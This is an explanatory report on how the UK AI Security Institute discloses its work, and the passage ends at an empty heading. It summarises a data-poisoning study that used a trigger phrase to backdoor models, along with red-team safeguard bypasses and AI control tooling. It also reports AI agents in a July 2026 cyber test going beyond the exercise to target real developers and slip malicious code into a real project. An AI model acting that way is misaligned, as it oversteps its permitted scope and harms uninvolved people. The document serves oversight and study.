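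Section 23 is stricter and normally has no public interest test. It covers information that comes from, or relates to, certain security bodies, including the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so section 23 could cover much of what AISI and the NCSC do together, including harmless material. Under either section, a department can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it holds the information, so someone who asked for AISI's report on a particular model might not find out whether there was one.

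If somebody requested the 600 chemistry and biology questions, the department could probably use section 24 to withhold any that pointed towards a weapon. Questions on textbook biology would be harder to withhold. The department might argue that releasing them would spoil the test and make the government worse at spotting dangerous models. It might also use section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs and depends on a minister's reasonable opinion that release would do harm. The department couldn't use the Act to give the questions only to a trusted professor, because a release under the Act is in effect a release to everyone, but it could share them with her privately under a confidentiality agreement.

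A requester who gets a refusal can ask the department to review it, then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. A minister can make this harder by signing a certificate that section 24 applies. The certificate is conclusive unless the tribunal quashes it, which it can do if the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing. Even with a certificate, the department has to apply the public interest test.

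### Security and embarrassment

A department can withhold a merely embarrassing finding by calling it a security matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar charge against AI companies, arguing that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They cite Anthropic's agreement, which forbids participants to discuss even a bypass that the company has fixed, unless the company consents. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in the rules but also direct experience of them.

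AISI has published some embarrassing material, including the sandbox experiment and a report on its own 2026 incident. This is some evidence that it doesn't always use security as an excuse to withhold such material, though outsiders can't see what it left out.

The best reply to the objection is that some findings can't be safely summarised. If AISI reported that a named model gave reliable help with a particular weapon, a terrorist would learn from that one sentence which model to use. The study of biological tools supports this worry, since the agents got most of what they needed from a short abstract, although they also had the training data.

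It is hard to tell whether AISI leaves out details for security or to keep companies happy. In December 2025, it published a comparison of two AI systems released six months apart. Its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of the better-protected one. AISI didn't name either system. Naming them would have pointed attackers to the easier target, but it would also have upset the company with the weaker safeguards.

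However, the security argument gets weaker with time. Once a company has fixed a weakness or withdrawn the model, there is much less reason to hide which model it was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep the harmful prompts and answers secret but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. AISI could apply the same rule to its own results and set a date for reconsidering each decision to withhold, after which it would need a new reason to keep the finding secret.

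The Information Commissioner and the tribunal can check whether an exemption applies, but not whether AISI's science is right, and they only get involved if somebody knows enough to make a request. AISI said in May 2024 that it was building a panel of outside advisers to review future publications alongside its own research directors and government experts. Partners such as SecureBio and CAISI can also spot flaws in their joint work with AISI. All of these reviewers take part at AISI's invitation, and no outside scientist has a legal right to rerun its private tests.

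## Research papers, blog posts and the report on AISI's own incident

Once a study has clearance, AISI can put it on its own website or on GOV.UK, post it to a preprint server, or submit it to a conference or journal. It often does two or three of these with the same study. The choice affects who reads the work and whether anyone outside government checks it first.

### Where AISI publishes

| Channel | Main readers | Speed | Who reviews the work | Named authors | Who controls timing and corrections |
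|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's website | AI developers, officials, journalists | Days, if AISI wants | AISI and its department | Usually none on blog posts, all on research pages | AISI, subject to departmental clearance |
| GOV.UK | The public, the press, Parliament | Timed to suit an announcement | Officials and press officers | None; the department is the author | The department; pages normally list later updates |
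| arXiv, the main preprint server in machine learning | Researchers | Usually a few days | Moderators, who don't check whether the results are right | All | The authors; old versions stay public beside new ones |
| A conference such as NeurIPS | Machine learning researchers | About seven months from submission | Several anonymous researchers | All, though reviewers don't see the names | The organisers set the dates |
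| A journal such as *Science* | Researchers in every field, and the press | Months, sometimes over a year | Experts whom the editor chooses | All | The journal, which prints formal corrections |

The main advantage of AISI's own site is speed, because AISI can publish there in less time than a journal would likely need to find reviewers. Its findings on Claude Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

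The website is also the easiest place to change something unnoticed. AISI's page for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is dated 23 October but links to a preprint from November. Somebody must have edited the page after it went up, and it has no note of the change. A new link is harmless, but a changed test score would be just as hard to spot. arXiv keeps earlier versions, so readers there could compare them.

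Conferences are slow for a field in which models go out of date within months. The ten papers AISI took to the NeurIPS conference in December 2025 had been submitted in May. Many were joint work, as AISI (2025) explained in its preview. One reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that popular tests often fail to measure what they are supposed to. For another project, AISI worked with the company Gray Swan AI on a public competition in which 2,000 people got AI agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times. AISI also had a booth with set hours for meeting its team, so it probably went to recruit as well as to present research.

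### How much AISI publishes

On 17 November 2026, AISI's public list of blog posts had 97 entries, the newest from 26 October. AISI labels most posts by subject, and these labels are the closest thing to an official count by type.

| Label on the post | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Red Team | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Engineering | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Control | 0 | 4 | 0 |
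| Human Influence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other labels | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No label or date | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

AISI increased its output from about two posts a month in 2024 to about four in 2026, and the growth came from technical work. Its category labels slightly overstate the growth in technical posts, because in 2024 AISI filed several of them under "Organisation", including its evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

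The 27 posts without a label or date are a bigger problem for anyone reconstructing what AISI published and when. The years given for them in the table are based on their position in the list. Almost all are technical, and they include the evaluations of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, and the report on AISI's own incident.

The main list omits four posts that appear in an older AISI list, as it stood in March 2026: three from autumn 2023, before or just as the institute was founded, and the May 2024 announcement of its San Francisco office. The count also leaves out papers that have no blog post.

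### The persuasion study in *Science*

AISI published its study of AI persuasion through three of these channels. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the model tried to change their minds. The researchers measured how far opinions moved compared with a control group, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

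Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry AI will do to persuade voters, made little difference in these experiments. Extra training for persuasiveness raised the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The methods that worked best got the models to make more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

The researchers posted a preprint on 18 July 2025. *Science* published the paper on 4 December, 20 weeks later, and AISI's blog post came out the same day. Specialists could therefore read the whole paper in July, but AISI didn't explain it to the general public until after peer review. That seems a sensible order for a government study of how to change voters' minds, whether or not AISI planned it.

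Peer review took as long as expected, but the preprint also made the results available in August. A department that insisted on journal publication first would have kept the results private for nearly five months, on top of the time needed for its own clearance.

### Writing a paper with Anthropic

In October 2025 AISI published a paper with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It was about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

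Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main attack only made the models produce gibberish. More harmful behaviour might be harder to plant, and commercial models are much larger than those in the study.

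AISI had a good reason to work with Anthropic, because training many models from scratch takes computing power and experience that few public bodies have. The finding does little to promote the company, since it concerns a weakness in the whole industry.

But AISI also tests Anthropic's models, and it published alignment tests of three of them seven weeks after the poisoning paper. Co-authors usually have to agree on every word of a paper, so the company has something close to a veto over a joint paper, which it may not have over an evaluation report. Having civil servants as co-authors also makes a company's research look more official. And people who have spent months working together may find it harder to write something damaging about each other's employer.

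There is some evidence that this didn't happen. Alexandra Souly, Xander Davies and Robert Kirk of AISI all helped write the poisoning paper. A year later all three helped write the alignment investigation, in which Järviniemi and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for its actions more often than any other model they tested. This is only one example, though, and the incident behind the investigation was already public by then.

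### Who owns the copyright

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the Crown owns the copyright in what civil servants write in the course of their duties. AISI researchers therefore can't transfer the copyright in their papers to a journal, as many journals ask authors to do. Publishers familiar with government scientists will often accept a licence to publish instead.

Preprints cause less trouble because arXiv needs only a non-exclusive licence to distribute the paper, which leaves the owner free to publish it elsewhere. Authors can also choose a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they give credit. That licence is very close to the Open Government Licence, the default for Crown material and GOV.UK pages, and the two are designed to be compatible. Somebody still needs authority to grant a licence on the Crown's behalf, which presumably comes with clearance.

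Joint papers have several owners. The 1988 Act gives the Crown only the copyright that arises from its employees' contributions. The rest of the poisoning paper presumably belongs to Anthropic, the Turing Institute, the universities involved or the individual authors. No owner can license the whole paper alone, so they all have to agree on the licence before anyone posts it. Copyright covers only the text and figures, so anyone may use the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model.

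### What a government factsheet adds

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 came out alongside a blog post on AISI's website, a separate document on GOV.UK and quotations from a minister. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) consists of four questions and answers and contains no test results.

The factsheet explains why the government published the report and how the government will use it. The reasons include transparency and better public understanding, but also to "highlight the world‑leading technical work" of AISI and give the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The last answer lists government policies, such as leaving AI to existing regulators and avoiding "rigid, one‑size‑fits‑all rules". AISI's tests don't show that this is the right way to regulate AI, but someone who read only the factsheet could easily think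 they did.

In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, AI minister Kanishka Narayan linked the report to economic growth and "national renewal". The same article noted that AISI had been careful not to present the report as policy recommendations. This roughly fits the Civil Service Code, which calls for officials to supply the facts and leave the politics to ministers. The factsheet is still useful because it records that the findings feed into policy decisions and talks with companies, so Parliament can later ask which decisions and talks.

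The division is less clear on AISI's own blog. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) starts from a promise the Prime Minister made at the United Nations three weeks earlier and explains how AISI would help deliver it. It also says that AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers. The post is partly technical advice and partly government policy, and it is listed with the test results.

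### What staff say about publishing

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came to the institute from Google DeepMind. In October 2024 he wrote a post on its blog about why he had joined and why he thought other technical people should. The post was clearly meant to help with recruitment, and it is one of very few listed there that name an individual author.

Press accounts emphasize independence from industry more than freedom to publish. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AISI's staff as studying AI's dangers "away from the conflicts of interest they’d face in the industry". The Indian Express reported that Davies, who leads the red team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. The work he described to the journalist is private. His team breaks a model's safeguards and tells the company, which then tries to fix them. The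 New York Times, where the article originated, agreed not to name a chatbot that had given his team instructions for making anthrax.

No AISI researchers seem to have complained publicly about blocked or softened papers. That is mildly encouraging, but less so than it would be at a university, because the Civil Service Code forbids AISI researchers from making such complaints in public, even after they leave. The favourable accounts are also limited as evidence, since the institute presumably approved all of them.

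A better guide is what researchers have been able to publish under their own names. AISI's staff have published in *Science*, at the main conferences and in preprints that criticise companies AISI depends on. These publications don't show what staff wanted to publish but couldn't.

### The July 2026 incident

Most of what AISI publishes is about other organisations' systems, but in August 2026 it had to decide how much to reveal about one of its own failures.

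Between 25 and 28 July, AISI had seven models attack two simulated computer networks in 122 runs to compare the networks. It gave the models internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. In ten of the runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

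| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AISI discovers the activity, stops the tests and declares a security incident |
| 3 August | AISI informs OpenAI, according to OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI publishes a blog post and a technical report; Anthropic comments the same day, and OpenAI also gives its own account |
| September | Anthropic analyses four incidents from other tests and leaves AISI's for later |
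| 1 October | AISI describes its security changes and says most evaluations can resume |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did |
| November | AISI's analysis appears as a preprint |

A week is very fast for a government department, especially for a technical report that the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. The model timetable for ordinary research allows up to a month for peer review alone, so clearance can evidently go faster when people want it to.

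In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI admitted that some of its instructions had been wrong and had led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet. It had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Its monitoring was not designed to watch an evaluation while it ran.

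AISI's wording elsewhere is more favourable to itself than the facts support. AISI said it had contained the incident within about an hour, and news reports repeated this. That hour is counted from a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI also called the activity "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although it had not been looking for it and learned of it because data was leaving its systems.

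The headline figure of ten runs in 122 also understates how often one model went out of bounds. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. AISI published these counts but not the percentage for Mythos 5. It did warn that most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the nine runs may not be independent evidence.

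AISI may not realistically have been able to keep the incident secret. The agents had acted in public, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and at least one outsider had already identified the code as malicious. AISI also had to tell GitHub, the people the agents had contacted and the two AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed similar incidents of their own in the previous weeks. AISI deserves credit for the detail it gave, but its decision to disclose would be stronger evidence of openness if nobody else had known.

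### What AISI withheld

AISI did not name the people its agents had targeted or the project the agents had tried to alter. Those people had done nothing wrong and had no reason to expect publicity from a government laboratory. AISI also withheld the name of the simulated network, which may still be useful as a private test, along with some technical details and the complete transcripts of the agents' actions.

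The technical report included extracts from the models' reasoning, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). iTnews also reported that AISI had searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. The search matters because a network alert revealed the July incident, and any earlier incidents might not have triggered one.

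AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. This was responsible, but it also removed evidence that outsiders could have examined, so they now depend almost entirely on AISI's and Anthropic's accounts.

For the October investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the full transcripts. They reran parts of the incident in simulation, changing what the model knew, and built 100 new scenarios to test eight models. Mythos 5 often went ahead with attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. Several other models, including two from OpenAI, did the same.

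AISI described Anthropic's analysis as independent, but it also wrote that the two teams had worked closely together and discussed their findings. They published on the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) called the result a "joint review", which is understandable but not quite right. Both organisations had something to lose, since AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model.

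That makes the planned review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, more important than either analysis. AISI said in August that it wanted METR to do the review, and in October that it was giving METR the transcripts. METR also relies on cooperation from AI companies, so it isn't a complete outsider, but it had no part in the July test.

### How outsiders judged the disclosure

Some commentators were more critical of the test than of the report. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, wrote "It happened again" and pointed out that this time a government institute had accidentally attacked other people's systems. A news report in Country News, an Australian newspaper, treated the incident as evidence of "the lax state of safeguards" around the testing of AI agents. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity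 stunt to show how powerful the companies' new models were. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, as AISI doesn't sell models and the report made it look careless.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said of the recent incidents that relying on detection "after the fact of an incident will not be enough". He did not single out AISI, but AISI had relied on after-the-fact detection. The NCSC then helped AISI to improve. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they ran, and changed how it designed evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it made these changes.

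Some details were misreported as the story spread. *Incident 1633* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, gives 26 July as the start of the activity, a day later than the date in AISI's report. Kumari wrote that Mythos 5 had carried on even when told that its target was a real person. Her article reads as if this happened in the original incident, but AISI found it in simulated reruns, where researchers had added that information themselves. AISI has little control over such mistakes, though a short, dated summary of which findings came from July and which from the reruns might have prevented Kumari's.

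Kumari also reported on an open letter from about 400 scientists in 34 countries. They doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough, and asked for independent oversight of advanced AI and a registry of serious safety incidents. With a registry, AISI would have had to report the July incident even if GitHub users had not seen it. Currently, a similar failure that left no public trace would become known only if AISI or a minister announced it.

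## Inspect and the other open-source tools

Software changes after release far more than a paper does. AISI's best-known software is Inspect, the framework it uses to run many of its tests. A minister approved the release of Inspect in spring 2024, but it is much less clear who approved the more than 280 further versions AISI had put out by the end of October 2026.

### One small evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's online guide to its Inspect framework starts with an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look.

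| Part of Inspect | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies the questions and the correct answers | Short stories about people who move things around a house |
| Solver | Gets an answer out of the model | Asks for step-by-step reasoning, collects the answer, then has the model criticise it |
| Scorer | Marks the answer | A language model compares the answer with the correct one |
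| Log | Records the whole run | A file that the tester can open in a viewer and read question by question |

In one of the questions, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. The model's answer will probably be a few sentences long, so the scorer can't check for an exact match. Instead, it uses a language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the target, "pantry".

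This question doesn't test for false beliefs, because Hannah moved the sweater herself and knows where it is, though a question about Noah would. The guide's other sample question asks where some boots were at the beginning of a story, which only tests memory. Such questions are useful for checking that the model has followed the story, and the full set presumably includes harder ones. Outsiders can judge the questions only because AISI published them.

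The tester starts the evaluation with one command that names the file and the model. To test another company's model, she changes only the model's name. The same parts work for much harder tests. In a hacking exercise, the dataset describes the target, the solver gives the model tools and lets it work in a sandbox for many steps, and the scorer checks whether the model found a hidden password.

### Why a shared framework helps

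Suppose AISI reports that a model got 80% on the Sally-Anne test, and a university team gets 65%. If each had written its own software, the team might spend weeks looking for the cause. With Inspect, the team can open AISI's evaluation file and see whether AISI let the model criticise its own answers, and which model marked them. If AISI also shares its log, the team can find the questions where the two runs differ and read both answers.

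A team trying to reproduce AISI's results needs to know which version of Inspect AISI used. On 6 October 2026, AISI fixed two scorers that had given full marks whenever Inspect's text clean-up removed the entire correct answer. Three days later, it changed how some tests order text and images, and warned that rerunning them might produce different scores. Two teams could therefore run the same file on the same model a month apart and get different results, even if neither made a mistake.

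When everyone uses one framework, a fault in a popular scorer can distort many organisations' results in the same direction. If they used separate programs, their results would probably differ, prompting someone to look for the reason.

A team that has only the Inspect framework can check AISI's method, but it can't repeat tests that use private questions or specially supplied models, so it has to trust AISI about those scores.

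### How Inspect became public

AISI's programmers probably created Inspect's repository, the online folder that holds the code and its history, around November 2023, when the institute began. This date is less certain than the later ones because Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, an entry in a catalogue of scientific software, gives the repository's age only as "over 2 years".

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
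|---|---|
| 3 April | Two packages, numbered 0.0.1 and 0.0.2, appear in the index from which programmers install software |
| 21 April | Version 0.3.2 appears, which AISI's changelog calls the "initial release" |
| 2 May | Local elections take place in England |
| 7 May | AISI reaches version 0.3.8 |
| 10 May | Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, announces the release |

In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Donelan said that she had "cleared" Inspect "to be open sourced" and, two sentences later, that she had open sourced it herself. Ministers seldom describe their part in an AISI publication so directly.

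The press release also said Inspect was available "from today", but anyone who knew the package's name could have installed it 19 days earlier. Donelan didn't say when she had given her clearance. She may have given it in April and let the press office choose a date, or AISI may have regarded the early packages as technical preparation that didn't need a minister's clearance, in which case the software was public before she had cleared it.

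The announcement may have waited until May because of the local elections, although the restrictions before such votes are fairly loose and AISI doesn't appear to have given a reason for the gap. The two dates have since caused some confusion. AISI's suggested citation for Inspect gives 10 May as the release date, while Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), from a European Commission website, dates the launch to April.

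Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave a more practical reason for the release than Donelan's point about British leadership. He said organisations could only work together on safety testing if they had a shared approach. He also wanted to give something back to open-source AI projects such as Pythia and OLMo, which publish their training data and code as well as their models.

Government standards for digital services already treated code written with public money as open by default, with limited exceptions that departments had to justify. Under those standards, AISI could have released Inspect without a minister's permission and would have needed a special reason to keep it closed. Donelan's clearance suggests that in practice AISI's software went through much the same process as any other government announcement, at least the first time.

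### Who approves the updates

To change Inspect, a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Automatic checks look for errors, and someone with the necessary rights accepts or rejects the change. When enough changes have accumulated, an automated process publishes a new version to the package index.

By about September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, developers had submitted 1,613 pull requests to the project and its maintainers had accepted 1,218. The average request took about 24 hours to close. Ministers could not have reviewed every request at that speed, and press officers probably did not either.

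Two accounts that seem to belong to J.J. Allaire, Inspect's creator, submitted 655 of the requests, and one other developer submitted 345, together making up 62% of the total. The package index listed only two maintainers. These figures don't show who accepted the changes, but they suggest that a few senior engineers decide on most updates. AISI does not appear to have published a rule about when an update needs approval from someone more senior.

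This is sensible for most updates, since a fix to a log viewer has no policy content and a 12-week wait would make the software useless. But some updates reveal confidential information. If AISI added support for an unreleased model under its real name, for example, anyone who read the code could learn about a company's plans.

Security fixes are the most delicate because users need to know about them in order to update, but attackers can learn from the same notes what to try on anyone who hasn't. The attacker could even be the model in the sandbox, if it has read the notes. In late October 2026, AISI disclosed that software under test could have caused older versions of Inspect to read a protected file. It also fixed a fault that had let agents' commands go unrecorded.

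The same month's updates include work on "sentinel", a feature for monitoring agents during a test. The July incident doesn't appear in the update notes, but anyone following the code could see AISI improving the kind of protection it had lacked then.

### The licence, the copyright and outside contributions

AISI released Inspect under the MIT licence. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The software comes without any warranty.

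Inspect's MIT licence lets an AI developer build it into a private testing system and keep the result to itself. A stricter "copyleft" licence would require anyone who distributes a changed version to share their changes on the same terms. That might have brought AISI more code from companies, but it might also have put them off, because many companies' lawyers are wary of copyleft.

In *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform*, a case study for the open-source industry body OpenUK, Allaire (2024) wrote that the institute chose open source to build trust and encourage others to take part. He argued that letting independent researchers examine the institute's methods would help win over policymakers sceptical of AI. He was promoting his own project, but the argument is fair, and it supports publishing the test questions as much as the framework.

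Crown copyright covers the civil servants' code as well as their papers, because the law treats code as a literary work. The MIT licence lets people use the code, but the Crown still owns it. The repository belongs to an account named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in February 2023, before AISI existed. The account's name doesn't affect the copyright, because the owner is the Crown rather than any one department.

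Outside contributors to Inspect, or their employers, presumably keep the copyright in their own code unless they have agreed otherwise, so the tool has many owners. AISI could stop publishing new versions, but it almost certainly couldn't revoke the license for versions it has already released.

Outsiders contribute to Inspect through pull requests, as AISI's staff do. The project's front page has instructions for setting up the code and running the standard checks before submitting anything. Outsiders don't need AISI's approval to write an extension as a separate package, for instance one that connects Inspect to a new kind of sandbox.

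Accepting code from strangers is risky. In AISI's July 2026 incident, a maintainer kept an agent's malicious code out of another project. Inspect also relies on its maintainers to review the code people send, and they were already closing more than 100 requests a month in the year to September 2025.

### Allaire and Meridian Labs

Before joining AISI, Allaire had a long record in open source, including work on RStudio and Quarto, which researchers use to analyse data and write up results. In 2024 he was a staff engineer at AISI and led Inspect's development. In 2026 AISI described Allaire, who had written much of the code, as Inspect's creator and "founder at Meridian Labs", an organisation outside the department.

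This could be good for Inspect because it makes the project less dependent on one department's budget and lets developers outside the civil service talk more freely to users and the press. But it also makes it harder to say who is accountable for an update. If someone at Meridian writes a change and AISI publishes it under the government's name, the minister is still formally accountable, even though nobody in the department may have written any of it.

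### Who uses Inspect

*Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) about its testing infrastructure, contains the best-known figures on Inspect. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI also wrote that other government institutions had adopted Inspect, but did not name them.

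The number of contributors is plausible. AISI counted more than 50 in late 2024, and Ecosyste.ms found 155 people or accounts submitting pull requests around September 2025. Ecosyste.ms also recorded 1.9 million downloads in a month, but this is poor evidence of popularity because automated systems often reinstall the same package many times a day.

The most informative account by a user is Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024). Apollo, a private evaluator, had used its own framework for tens of thousands of test samples. It tried Inspect for three months before deciding to switch. Converting its tests for partners who used other software had been "quite painful", and Apollo hoped that Inspect would become the common standard.

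Apollo also listed drawbacks to switching. It would have less control over the design, and moving its old tests might take weeks. Its own framework suited its needs better and was stricter about catching certain programming errors. The Inspect team seems to have persuaded Apollo by often answering complicated questions within hours and sometimes adding a feature by the next morning. Apollo was praising a quick, informal way of working that departmental clearance tends to prevent.

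AISI later described Apollo's reasons for switching to Inspect slightly more favourably than Apollo had. In the Playbook post, AISI wrote that Apollo had switched because of "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and tools for looking inside models. Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add such features in future. The difference is small, because Inspect already had a form of sandbox by then.

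METR, the non-profit evaluator, is the other well-documented user. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and said METR had built its own open-source platform on top of it. AISI chose the quotation for its own post, but the claim is specific, and METR seems unlikely to have invented a dependence on someone else's software.

### What AISI released next

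In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire introduced a collection of ready-made evaluations in 2024, which AISI had built with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The collection included well-known tests of coding, hacking and general knowledge. Some had taken a lot of time to set up, but people could now run them with one command. Outsiders can add their own evaluations, and more than a dozen had done so by the launch.

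AISI later released its sandboxing toolkit, which provides ways to isolate an agent so that it can run code without reaching the rest of the tester's systems. ControlArena is for experiments in AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Inspect Scout searches the records of past runs for signs of problems such as cheating. These records can be far too long for a person to read. AISI has also released two other pieces of research software, optstop and Transect.

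The Engineering Playbook is a guide to the whole system, with code for some of it. It covers how to:

- write evaluations
- isolate them safely
- manage and audit calls to companies' models
- give researchers computers and data
- run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer

AISI wrote that other organisations could use what it released to build "their own AISI". But it published only "parts" of its system and linked to code "where it exists". It didn't explain how it chose which parts to leave out.

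Neither the Inspect Evals announcement nor the Playbook post quotes a minister. Ministers may have cleared both without making a statement, but given how much AISI was releasing by 2026, it seems more likely that its software had become routine enough for officials to approve.

### The NHS closes its code

On 29 April 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, departed from the policy that government code should be open by issuing an internal note known as SDLC-8. From 11 May "all source code repositories must be private by default", according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption, as Linuxiac's *NHS England May Make Public GitHub Repositories Private Over AI Concerns* (2026) reported, and an internal Engineering Board had to approve each one.

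NHS England feared that AI models could read its public code in bulk and find weaknesses to attack. It was particularly worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability AISI had described in an evaluation published two weeks earlier. The fear had some basis. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that NHS England acted after it learned of weaknesses in its systems through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defence.

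*NHS to close-source hundreds of GitHub repos over AI, security concerns* (Jones, 2026) reported that the closure was supposed to be temporary. In a message leaked to the blog shkspr.mobi, a senior technical figure said it would last "until we're on top of that risk" (*NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*, 2026). Neither description included an end date.

NHS England may already have been losing interest in open source. It had removed its open-source policy from its website, as Digital Health News reported in *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*. A spokesperson called this a routine clean-up of policies that had lapsed in 2021, but someone working with NHS England told the reporters that the real reasons were security and a lack of staff to maintain public code.

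#### The replies

The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for software anyone can use and change, objected on 4 May in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026). It argued that attackers can study a running system without its source code, and that making code private doesn't remove the copies people already have. Making code private does stop independent experts from finding and reporting faults.

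Ten days later, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for digital services across government, and DSIT, AISI's parent department, replied by publishing *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They didn't name the NHS, but they addressed its argument directly, citing AISI's test of Mythos as evidence that attackers would soon need less time to exploit a weakness.

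GDS and DSIT accepted that source code helps attackers, and that AI might make it more useful to them. But they considered the extra help modest compared with the damage from weak systems that nobody repairs quickly. They told departments to keep code open by default and to write a short threat model before closing any of it. The threat model has to identify the attacker, what the attacker would gain from seeing the code, and a realistic way this could lead to harm. Exceptions should be narrow and have a time limit.

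They also set a minimum standard for public code. Each repository needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report weaknesses, automatic checks for outdated components and passwords left in the code, and deadlines for fixing serious weaknesses. A team that can't meet this standard should fix the system or shut it down, because making the code private doesn't remove the weaknesses.

Terence Eden, former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, called the reply "brutal" in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026). He had helped write the policies that NHS England was abandoning, so he was not neutral. He wanted GDS to be able to veto such decisions.

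#### How good the case for closure was

Some security experts supported caution, and their case is stronger than critics allowed. An archived copy shows the code as it was in May and becomes less accurate as NHS staff change their systems, so closure gives some protection to any code they write later. An organisation with hundreds of repositories and too few people to maintain them may also need time to find faults before attackers do.

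This would justify closing particular repositories for a few months while somebody checks them, but not closing everything indefinitely. Many of the NHS's public repositories held website components and design guides, including a tool for cookie notices, and it is hard to see how publishing that tool's code would help an attacker.

Kimmich and John also cited AISI's July 2026 finding that leading open-weight models were only four or five months behind the best closed ones at hacking. They concluded that a closure based on what one restricted model can do would soon be out of date. That is true, but the finding also supports the case for closure. If anyone can soon download a model that reads code as well as Mythos does, more people will be able to exploit public code, and the NHS will have less time to repair it.

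GDS's argument about repair speed is therefore the better one, because it holds however many attackers there are. It also implies that NHS England's real problem may have been a lack of staff, which hiding the code would not solve.

#### What happened afterwards

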